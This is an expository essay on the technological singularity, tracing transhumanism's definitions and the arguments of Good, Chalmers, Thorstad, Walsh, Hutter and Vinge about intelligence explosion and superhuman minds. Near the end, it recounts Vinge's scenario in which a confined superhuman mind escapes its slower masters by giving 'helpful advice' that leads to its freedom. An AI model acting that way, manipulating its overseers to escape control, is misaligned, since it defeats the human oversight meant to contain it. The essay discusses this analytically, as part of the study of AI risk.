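# The technological singularity in transhumanist thought and its competing definitions

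## What transhumanism is and where the word "singularity" came from

Transhumanism is the view that humans may, and should, use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and fixed intelligence. The word also refers to the movement that formed around this view in the late twentieth century. Many of its members expect a technological singularity, a turning point in history caused by technology. Authors disagree on what makes it a turning point. Some mean the creation of a machine more intelligent than any human, some mean a steady acceleration of technical progress, and others mean a date after which nobody alive today could guess what happens. The best-known early texts for the words "transhumanism" and "singularity" are unrelated and appeared in 1957 and 1958.

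### Transhumanism in its own texts

In his five-page essay *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015), the British biologist Julian Huxley compared humanity to someone who has become managing director of evolution without applying for the job. He thought that most people live far below their capacity and that the species could, "if it wishes", raise itself as a whole to a better kind of existence. He called this belief transhumanism, which he defined as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He proposed to get there through education, techniques of spiritual development, less ugly towns and a policy to slow population growth. He did not include thinking machines, implants or drugs. Huxley did name a threshold, though an odd one by later standards. He wrote that once enough people can truly say they believe in transhumanism, humanity will be on the verge of a life as different from ours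 as ours is from that of Peking man.

The word is a little older. The website Critical Posthumanism quotes a 1951 article in which Huxley wrote of humanity trying to overcome its limitations and "arrive at fuller fruition". *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016), a French study of the word's history, also dates it to 1951, whereas several academic articles give 1927. It mentions a suggestion that Huxley got the word from the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall, who used it in 1940.

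The modern sense of "transhumanism" comes from Max More, an English-trained philosopher who moved to California and co-founded the Extropy Institute, the first organisation devoted to transhumanism. By his account, he coined the word independently, and Huxley's use came to light only years later. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* repeats More's 1990 definition, which covers any outlook on life that wants science and technology, guided by life-promoting values, to carry "the evolution of intelligent life" further and faster, past the human form and its limits. Huxley held that man would remain man, whereas More writes that people can become "something no longer accurately described as human". An early *Transhumanist FAQ* draws the same distinction between Huxley and More.

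More uses "posthuman" for the resulting being, which descends from humans or was made by them and has capacities far beyond those of any present human. Posthumans, as he describes them, think far better than we do, choose the form of their bodies, and do not fall ill or grow old, but he still expects them to have troubles of their own. More differs from Huxley over means less than it may seem, because he counts psychological methods and the design of organisations and economies as "technology".

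The word "transhumanism" covers both a value claim, that radically changing human beings is permissible and good, and a forecast, that such changes are coming. Most people who are keen on radical enhancement also expect it to happen, so the two claims are easy to confuse, but neither follows from the other. Someone could expect people to live to 300 by 2200 and be horrified, or long for it and think the body will never allow it.

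Published definitions mix the two in different proportions. The formal definition of Humanity+, now the movement's main organisation, which the site What is Transhumanism? reproduces, affirms both the "possibility and desirability" of fundamentally improving the human condition. The Oxford English Dictionary's entry, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reported in *OED adds "transhumanism"* (2008), has only a belief that the human race "can evolve beyond its current limitations". Whether it should is left out. More himself pulled the parts asunder in a mailing-list message, *Defining "transhumanism", a new suggestion* (1998). For the movement he kept possibility and desirability together. For anyone who needed a "non-normative" definition he offered the view that people can overcome their limits within "the next couple of centuries". Desirability has gone and a time span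 has come in. (The sentence still has a stray "both" in front of "possible", presumably a leftover from "both possible and desirable".)

The forecast also varies in strength, since saying that something "can" happen is a much weaker claim than saying it "will". The German magazine Telepolis introduced More's *From Human to Posthuman* by announcing that "humanity's time is almost up", because people were about to transcend it. More took a more cautious position around 2009 in *H+*, an essay for Metanexus, where he wrote that transhumanism tries to shape better futures and does not predict specific ones. The claim that a singularity will happen is a forecast, and a person can accept it without welcoming it.

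### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value or otherwise stops behaving as it does elsewhere. A simple example is 1/x at x = 0. The function equals 1 when x is 1, 10 when x is 0.1, and 1,000 when x is 0.001. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined, but it behaves normally on either side of that point.

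The same shape can describe growth over time. An example is a quantity equal to 1/(t₀ − t), where t is the date in years and t₀ is a fixed future date. Ten years before t₀, the quantity is 0.1. One year before, it is 1, and about nine hours before, it is roughly 1,000. Growth that reaches infinity at a definite date, as this formula does at t₀, has a finite-time singularity.

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals but never becomes infinite. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and more than 10³⁰ times larger after a hundred, but it is still finite at every date. The blog post *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* makes this point about Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who did most to make the singularity famous and whose case rests on exponential trends. Kurzweil accepts it. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024),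 he calls the word a metaphor and denies that rates of change will actually become infinite. An exponential curve has no point that marks the singularity, so the date has to be based on something else.

In physics, the standard example of a singularity is the centre of a black hole. In theory, gravity has squeezed matter there to zero size and infinite density, and the equations stop giving usable answers. The infinity may well be a sign that the theory no longer applies. Kurzweil takes this view in his 2024 book and in the epilogue to his earlier one, *Singularity is Near Epilogue* (2005). He argues that quantum mechanics does not allow a real infinity at the centre.

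A black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary around the centre from inside which nothing, including light, can escape. An outside observer cannot see what happens inside it, but a traveller falling into a large enough black hole could cross the horizon without noticing anything special, and would reach the centre only later.

Writers on technology often confuse a black hole's singularity with its event horizon. Veneer Magazine, for instance, describes an object passing the point from which no information escapes and calls that a singularity. The mistake is understandable, because these writers usually want to invoke a property of the horizon. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, quotes the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 likened the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".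 Vinge used the image of the centre, but his complaint that nobody could see past it to write a believable story fits a horizon.

The technological use of the word borrows from both mathematics and physics. It takes from mathematics the curve that shoots upward and the point where the formula fails. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains the name this way, with the rate of progress as the function. Physics is the source of the place where known laws stop working and the region that outsiders cannot see into. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* combines the two when it describes technology accelerating "off the map". Kurzweil's numbers all concern growth, but he writes that he chose the metaphor because it captures our inability to comprehend what is coming.

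The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, calls his singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". That seems a bit unfair to an author who is open about using a metaphor. But a writer can use the word to move from "very fast" to "unknowable" without arguing for the step. The step needs an argument because slow change can take everyone by surprise, while very fast change can be quite predictable. Chip makers, for example, spent decades planning around Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

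### Ulam's recollection of von Neumann

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" for a turning point in human history is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the Hungarian-born mathematician who did founding work in game theory and on electronic computing. Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, had been von Neumann's friend for some twenty-five years when von Neumann died on February 8, 1957. The obituary mentions the idea in only one sentence, which recalls a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". Ulam wrote that this gives the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

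It combines two ideas, that change is speeding up and that human affairs in their familiar form will end. It does not mention machines, let alone machines more intelligent than people, and it gives no date or indication of whether the event would be welcome.

Ulam's sentence about the singularity does not mention intelligent machines, although he knew about von Neumann's work on computing. A few pages later, he describes von Neumann's interest in computing and the nervous system, and his unfinished theory of automata (abstract machines that follow rules). If the two men had linked the singularity to artificial minds, Ulam could easily have said so. Next to the sentence, he reports von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". In that context, the singularity could be as much about what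 people will care for as about what their tools can do, though one sentence is too little evidence to decide.

Ulam's phrase may also have a mathematical meaning. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes as close as one likes to every possible value, however small the region around the point, instead of simply growing towards infinity. Ulam may have meant only "fundamental" by "essential". But on the next page he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting politics from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where its values are already known. No such extension can pass through a singularity. If Ulam had this in mind, which is a guess, his singularity was already a limit on forecasting.

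Later authors have added to the passage. More dates the conversation to 1958, a year after von Neumann died, and cites it for the idea of progress "driven by machine super-intelligence". Danaylov attributes the sentence about the singularity to von Neumann and adds an "alleged" definition about progress becoming "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated", words that are not in Ulam's passage. Ulam puts von Neumann's remark about the human mind in quotation marks but not the next sentence, which mentions the singularity, so the phrase could be Ulam's own. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer (1957) sent with the first draft, Ulam apologised that the draft was "written in haste" and still uncorrected. The passage is good evidence that the two men once discussed accelerating change, but it is not evidence of what von Neumann believed about artificial intelligence.

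### The machines, and three questions

The idea that machines could surpass human intelligence came from a separate, older line of thought. Danaylov's collection opens with R. Thornton, an editor who wondered in 1847 whether calculating machines, once perfected, might "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects". It also quotes Alan Turing, the pioneer of computing, who expected in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good developed the idea into an argument in 1965, and Vinge linked it to the word "singularity". Three terms from this line of thought recur in nearly everything written on the subject since.

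Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, which Danaylov quotes, includes social skills and general wisdom among those fields and leaves open whether the intellect runs on a computer, a network or cultured brain tissue. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a better one, which then does the same. Many authors expect this process to lead from AGI to superintelligence. The definitions don't guarantee that it would, or that it would happen quickly, since each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.

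Danaylov's list of seventeen definitions of the singularity actually contains sixteen, because the last entry invites readers to write their own. With so many definitions in use, it helps to ask the same three questions about each.

The cause of the singularity might be one kind of machine, technology in general, or the enhancement of human brains. In Ulam's sentence, it is technology in general.

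For Ulam, the singularity is reached when human affairs "as we know them" end, but two honest observers could disagree for years over whether that had happened.

It is also unclear whether the singularity is a moment or a period. In mathematics the word refers to a point, but Kurzweil's 2005 definition begins with "a future period". Ulam wrote only of approaching the singularity and did not say how long it would last.

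## A machine that can do everything humans do, including building better machines

The best-known argument for a singularity caused by machines comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human minds far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

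Good attached a condition, often omitted, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* quotes it, but the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, both end the quotation just before that clause. Good was keen to see the machine built, and his paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on its early construction. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry but declined to guess how later ones would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

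Good deserves credit for the idea, but as Walsh points out, he wrote "intelligence explosion" and not "singularity". Later accounts blur this distinction. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits him in its title, and Gizmodo says discussions of the Singularity rarely leave out his passage, which it calls "a simple and elegant proof".

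Good's definition specifies what would count as an ultraintelligent machine, and it gives no reason to think that anyone will build one. It is hard to dispute that designing machines is an intellectual activity, although making them also takes factories, materials and tests. A machine that outdoes every person at design can design something better than any person could, but it doesn't immediately follow that it can design something better than itself.

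Chalmers fills this gap by arguing that if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Because it is a better designer than any human, it can surpass that limit and so design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

Such a machine could lead to a series of machines, each better than the last, but that does not by itself amount to an explosion. A series can rise forever and stay under a ceiling, as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on stay under 1. Good's explosion also requires that the improvements stay large and come quickly, and that the machines actually make them.

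### What "everything" could mean

Good compares his machine with one person at a time, "any man however clever". People who speak of a machine that can do everything humans do may mean a lower or higher standard.

At a minimum, "everything humans do" means everything one average person can do. An average person cannot design a computer chip or improve a learning algorithm, so a machine that only just met this standard could not take over its own development. If "everything" means what the best person in each field can do, it includes chip design and AI research. Good's definition requires the machine to surpass even the best people by a wide margin.

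The word can also mean what humanity can do collectively, since nobody builds a computer alone. A machine could outperform every individual engineer and still produce less than all of them together. Conversely, ten million copies of a middling researcher might match the output of the world's researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses this collective standard. It measures the total research effort of AI systems by how many human researchers, working remotely, would be needed to contribute as much, and it puts the number of working human researchers at roughly ten million.

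Walsh asks whether a machine must surpass the average person or the smartest human ever before runaway growth begins. He sees no reason why any level of human intelligence should be a tipping point. Defenders sometimes answer that humans are special because they alone can design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this answer assumes, without proving it, that people are clever enough to build something that sets off runaway growth.

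A system that is superb at AI research but hopeless at law, cookery and conversation fails every reading of "everything", yet it might be able to improve itself. Chalmers allows for this by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". His restated version needs only a self-amplifying ability, meaning that a system with more of it can build systems with proportionately more again. Programming might be such an ability. Whether other abilities would grow along with it depends on how closely they are connected to programming, and Chalmers finds such growth more plausible for doing science than for being happy. He adds that the process could in principle start from a system well below human level overall, as long as it could improve itself, though he knows of no clear practical example.

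A system that did all human work except AI research, from teaching and nursing to drafting contracts and running the power grid, might well end human affairs "as we know them", in Ulam's phrase. But no machine would be designing its successor, and Good would not call this one ultraintelligent. The nearest thing to a feedback loop would be indirect, as people who had lost their jobs moved into AI research and the extra wealth paid for chips.

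A system could also match every researcher in the world and still have to wait for scarce chips and slow experiments. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022), drawing on the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, points out that if engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. For example, if improving an AI model takes 90 days of thinking and coding and 10 days of waiting for test results, researchers who thought infinitely fast would still need 10 days.

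So full generality is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-improvement. The narrow AI researcher could improve itself without being general, and the universal researcher could still reach a point where it can't improve further.

### AI, AI+ and AI++

Chalmers wrote the most careful version of Good's argument. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In a report for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies on one of his talks, a writer complained that he "consistently refused to define" the terms. The 2010 paper does define them, although the mouse comparison provides no way to measure the gap.

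Chalmers argues that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after that. He concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" is the sum of the three steps. Chalmers chose these spans to be cautious and thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps. On his stated figures, though, getting from AI to AI++ could take most of a lifetime, so his singularity is a period of time. He calls Good's intelligence explosion a "singularity" whether or not anything becomes infinite, and in a later reply to 26 commentaries he treats the two terms as synonyms.

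Every step of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage or a human decision not to proceed. AI+ systems might also refuse to build successors, perhaps because they see that successors are not in their interest. Chalmers doesn't count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would reduce his conclusion to the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. He thinks a lack of will is the most likely defeater. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy about this, the consensus was that the US government would not block AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

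Chalmers gives two arguments that AI is possible. The first is that the brain is a machine, and if people learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the simulation will be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Philosophers such as John Searle have objected that a simulated brain might lack a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by judging intelligence purely by behaviour, because superintelligent behaviour would transform the world with or without a mind behind it. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on processes that no ordinary computer can carry out, and Chalmers replies that engineers could then build devices that use those processes. He admits that a nonphysical mind steering the brain would weaken the argument, but he sees little evidence for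 one.

The next step, from AI to AI+, depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers asks for an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the usual way of making human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more exactly does not help either, since past a certain point it only gives a better copy. Machine learning looks more promising because people can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

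Enhanced humans could also take this step. Chalmers measures AI+ against present-day people and counts a person with brain implants as partly artificial, so a sufficiently enhanced human would qualify as AI+. He expects enhancement to be a first stage at best, because living tissue is slow.

Walsh argues that the optimism about machine learning confuses being good at a task with being able to get better at learning. Deep learning had greatly improved speech and image recognition by 2016, but recognising speech had not improved deep learning. Human researchers had improved deep learning themselves, with a good deal of effort. Walsh adds that people, too, find it much easier to learn a new skill than to learn how to learn.

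This is a good objection to the view that general skill automatically brings self-improvement. It has less force against Chalmers, because at this stage he only needs somebody to improve the method, and humans can do that. The evidence has also changed since 2016. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that by March 2025 AI systems matched human experts on machine-learning optimisation problems with a time limit of up to about four hours. In 2026, AI companies were measuring how much of their own research AI systems did. Walsh's example of a speech recogniser does not cover systems trained to do AI research.

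### How quickly one generation follows another

Whether the third step, from AI+ to AI++, leads to an explosion depends on how long each generation takes and how much it improves on the last.

The fastest scenario comes from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, which developed a 1985 argument by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In this scenario, computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once computers do the research, a machine that runs twice as fast does two years of work in one. Successive doublings then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and never total more than 4 years. Chalmers adds the assumption that intelligence rises by 10% per generation. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence would grow beyond any finite limit.

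The table compares this with slower patterns. The starting level of intelligence is 1, and the figures are meaningful only if intelligence can be measured on such a scale.

| Time per generation | Gain per generation | Level at 4 years | Level at 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, … | 10% each time | No finite value | No finite value |
| 2 years each time | 10% each time | 1.21 | 2.59 |
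| 2 years each time | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, … | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 1.21 | 1.21 |

With equal times and equal gains, growth is exponential and never stops, but a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, or 98 years. If the gains halve each time, intelligence never gets more than about 21% above where it started. In the last row, infinitely many generations still fit into four years, but the total gain is the same 21%. In Walsh's version, the first improvement is half the starting level and each later one is half the one before, so the system never gets past double its original intelligence.

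Shrinking gains do not always produce a ceiling, though. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by its number in the sequence (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence rises without limit but takes more than 600 generations to double.

Nobody expects the top row to come literally true. The 49th generation, which completes a hundredfold increase, would have about a fifth of a microsecond to design its successor. Light travels less than 70 metres in that time. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinite version and expects a push towards whatever limits physics sets.

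A more realistic variant gives every generation a minimum time, say one month for manufacturing and tests. This removes the infinity, and growth settles at 10% a month for as long as the gains hold. A hundredfold increase would still take only about seven and a half years. Shrinking gains threaten the explosion much more than delays of this kind, which prevent the mathematical singularity but otherwise have little effect.

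### Whether the gains hold up

Chalmers's argument assumes a "proportionality thesis", which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a hundred generations of machines are enough to reach superintelligence, the thesis only has to hold for those generations.

Walsh notes that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale used to measure it, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly. Chalmers agrees, and asks only for a measure that fits ordinary judgements of who or what is more intelligent.

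His main evidence for the thesis is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He writes that a fairly small difference in design ability made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. The comparison also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Thorstad is right, because the example shows only that design ability can matter a lot at one moment, while the thesis is about a long series of moments.

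Thorstad's own argument starts from the growing difficulty of research. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept up Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 only by adding people and money, as the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries would be gone for them too.

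The chip figures are weaker evidence against an accelerating feedback loop than they appear. Over 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, at a rate of once every two years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. If the chips had done the research themselves, and each doubling of transistors had also doubled the research effort, they would have supplied far more effort than the research required. A feedback loop can therefore speed up even as research gets harder, provided that each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires.

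Thorstad has a stronger argument for doubting that better hardware adds that much capacity. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in step with hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which nobody believes. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power had brought at best linear gains in performance.

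This is evidence against the idea that better hardware alone makes each machine vastly cleverer. It is weaker evidence against growth in the number of machines. A company that can run its AI researchers at half the cost can run twice as many, even if none is cleverer. The additional researchers will partly duplicate each other's work, but the total research effort still increases.

Intelligence may also have an upper limit. Walsh expects AI to become more intelligent than humans and doubts only the runaway growth. He notes that complex systems often have limits, such as Dunbar's number, a link between brain size and group size in primates that limits human social groups to between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Some problems are also beyond any ordinary computer, however fast. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to stop near the upper limit of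 possible intelligence. Walsh grants that humans need not be close to the limit, but says it need not be far above us either. Neither has evidence about where the limit lies, so neither has a clear advantage on this point.

Chalmers writes that even if gains in intelligence tail off, a modest gain combined with a large increase in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

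### Whether faster means more intelligent

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) agrees with most of what Chalmers says but asks what an intelligence explosion would consist of. Speed alone doesn't seem to be enough. Walsh, borrowing from Vinge, makes the same point with the example of a dog that thinks faster but still cannot play chess.

Hutter imagines a society of software minds living in a virtual world. If the computers running it become twice as fast, the minds and their surroundings speed up together, so the inhabitants notice no change unless they can observe the outside world, where people would appear to slow down. If the computers kept speeding up quickly enough, the inhabitants would live through an endless future in a finite amount of outside time.

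The extra computing power could instead support more inhabitants, each no more intelligent than before. The society as a whole might be more intelligent, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear sign that decisions improve as more individuals take part in them. The minds get more time to think about each observation, and so perhaps make better decisions, only if they speed up relative to their surroundings.

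People outside the virtual world would not be able to follow events much better than those inside. They could record what happened and play it back slowly, but they would fall further and further behind. Since efficiently compressed information looks like random noise, they might not even recognise what they saw as thought. This assumes an "inward" explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter turns into ever better computers. In an "outward" explosion, the computers spread over more and more matter. People outside would certainly notice this, since Hutter expects them to lose the competition for resources.

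Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be invisible to everyone, both inside and outside the virtual society where it occurs. This would make it hard to test whether the singularity has arrived. But his extreme cases depend on that society being more or less sealed off. Machines that cured diseases or designed new engines for people would leave evidence, and judging intelligence by behaviour, as Chalmers does, would be enough to detect it.

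Hutter also treats the upper limit on intelligence more exactly than Walsh does. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, and further thought can't help a player who already has it. Chess has one too, although finding it by brute calculation is infeasible. Hutter and a colleague had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and turned this into a score between zero and one. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it. On this definition intelligence has an upper limit, which seems to rule out an explosion.

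Hutter recognizes that a maximum level of intelligence would not necessarily rule out an explosion. Humans might be so far below the maximum that the climb would look like an explosion to them, and near the maximum a tiny advantage might decide every contest. He doubts that humans are already close to the maximum, but he cannot exclude it.

### The case for an explosion in 2025

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from measured trends and does not address the nature of intelligence. When it was written, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends let the "population" of AI systems grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grew by about 4% a year. If AI systems started with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers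 and grew at that rate, they would match the world's ten million human researchers in about a year and a half.

Much of this growth comes from human-run companies buying more chips and finding better methods, not from self-improvement in Good's sense, so it could continue for a while even if no AI system ever improved another. The paper's cautious scenario has no feedback loop and assumes that the largest training runs have stopped growing. Even in this scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year once it reaches the human level, or about ten millionfold in a decade.

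The paper estimates that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over ten years to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. This estimate allows for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. The paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which is still far below the increase in the cautious scenario. It predicts that mathematics and computer science will advance much faster than fields such as drug development. It suggests that in the slower fields, AI systems could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the best experiments and analysing the results.

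That last reply is only a partial answer. A better experiment can teach more, but a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years can't be finished sooner. The trends are also extrapolations, and the paper concedes that scaling might bring smaller and smaller improvements.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes Good's recursion as a "software feedback loop", in which AI systems improve the algorithms of later AI systems on existing chips. To sustain the loop, each doubling of research effort must at least double software performance, over many doublings. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles performance and the next improves it only by a factor of 1.5, the process peters out. Past figures from several areas of software suggest that doubling effort has usually more than doubled performance, and on that basis the paper gives a "roughly even chance" of a loop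 that accelerates.

Hutter had called an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible, even with better algorithms. He gave little argument for this, whereas the 2025 estimate at least rests on data. But researchers made those past gains while their computing power for experiments was growing, so the figures may overstate what a loop could achieve without new chips. The paper argues that there is room for improvement because language models seem to need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. This suggests that a loop, if it started, could run for a long time before reaching a limit.

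The dispute with Thorstad is narrower than the two titles suggest. Thorstad rejects growth that continues until machines surpass humans by as much as humans surpass mice, but he accepts that research can speed up for a time. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold acceleration, which his bottleneck example permits. Ten such years followed by a slowdown would be consistent with both papers, and would bring many inventions by machines but perhaps no AI++.

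## Superhuman intelligence and the limits of prediction

Good's argument is about what an ultraintelligent machine would build. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, was more interested in how little people could predict about a world with minds greater than their own. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that humanity was on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. The cause would be "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence", which he expected between 2005 and 2030.

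Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence about von Neumann and remarks that von Neumann still seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. He still held this view in 1998, when he agreed with Nick Bostrom that even nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, would not bring a singularity by itself. On this view, tools and design problems would become so complicated that progress would level off.

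### Four routes to a greater mind

Vinge's 1993 essay describes four ways in which superhuman intelligence could come about. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to their computers that they would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since only one had to succeed. But all except the biological route rely heavily on better computer hardware, so an end to hardware improvements would hold back three of the four.

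Only a superintelligent computer would resemble Good's machine. If a gene therapy gave a thousand children minds far beyond those of anyone who has ever lived, technology would have created greater-than-human intelligence without any machine designing its successor. It is not quite clear whether Vinge would count this as the Singularity. He calls superhumanity the essence of the Singularity, but he also refers to "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". The children would be superhuman at once, but there would be no runaway until they, or machines they designed, began to create minds greater than their own.

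Vinge probably saw no need to choose, because he expected greater minds to create still greater ones, faster each time. He argued by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests every design in the real world, which takes many generations. People can test a "what if" in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave us as far behind as we have left other animals.

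The analogy makes faster progress plausible but gives no rate. In a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), Anders Sandberg points out that Vinge's essay has no quantitative model and calls this passage a restatement of Good's intelligence explosion.

It would be hard to tell whether a network had become superhumanly intelligent. Vinge already credited Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, with a "group mind" that kept complex computer systems from breaking down. He thought the Internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". The slightly changed magazine version, *Technological Singularity*, omits that clause and says only that progress on the Internet is the fastest of the projects it lists. Neither version explains how a superhuman network would differ from a very useful one.

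### A faster mind and a greater one

Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind in an argument about confinement. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could lock up superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that the prisoner, given a few years, could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time.

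Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" to describe a mind that is human in every way except that it runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" involves more than speed, though he admits that it is hard to say exactly what. He gives the example of a speeded-up dog, which Walsh later borrowed, and doubts that even a thousand years of experience would give the dog any human insight. He thinks that most speculation about superintelligence is based on the weak kind, but that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity should start from the strong kind.

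A human mind running at high speed would be easier to predict than a strongly superhuman one. It would be hard to keep up with, but its motives and ideas would be familiar, and a patient reader could follow its notes. The strongly superhuman minds Vinge described would exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. He doubted that good and evil, as people now understand them, would still apply, because those ideas assume separate and unchanging minds.

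Bostrom raised a borderline case in 1998, when he suggested that the first superintelligences might be uploads, human minds copied into computers and then sped up. In a reply included in a selection of mailing-list posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge thought that uploads would be only weakly superhuman and "would not become much greater within themselves", although the outside world would be facing a form of superhumanity. So speed alone can meet Vinge's condition for a singularity, at least as outsiders would see it, but it gives much less reason to expect an incomprehensible world.

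### Amplifying people

Vinge favored routes to superhuman intelligence that start from people. He used "intelligence amplification", or IA, to mean better networks and better links between people and computers, and he thought it very likely to be a much easier route than pure AI. Humans already have working minds, and improving one ought to be easier than finding out what a mind is and then building one from nothing.

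By this standard, some amplification had already happened. Vinge thought a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. That doesn't make the pair superhuman in his sense, and he never states how much further they would have to go.

He did suggest what to work on. Chess tournaments could admit teams of one human and one computer, to find out what a person could add to a program that already beat almost everyone. Software could help a group work as a single "combination organism". Even a direct brain link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who would otherwise have to pick words from menus. A connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision.

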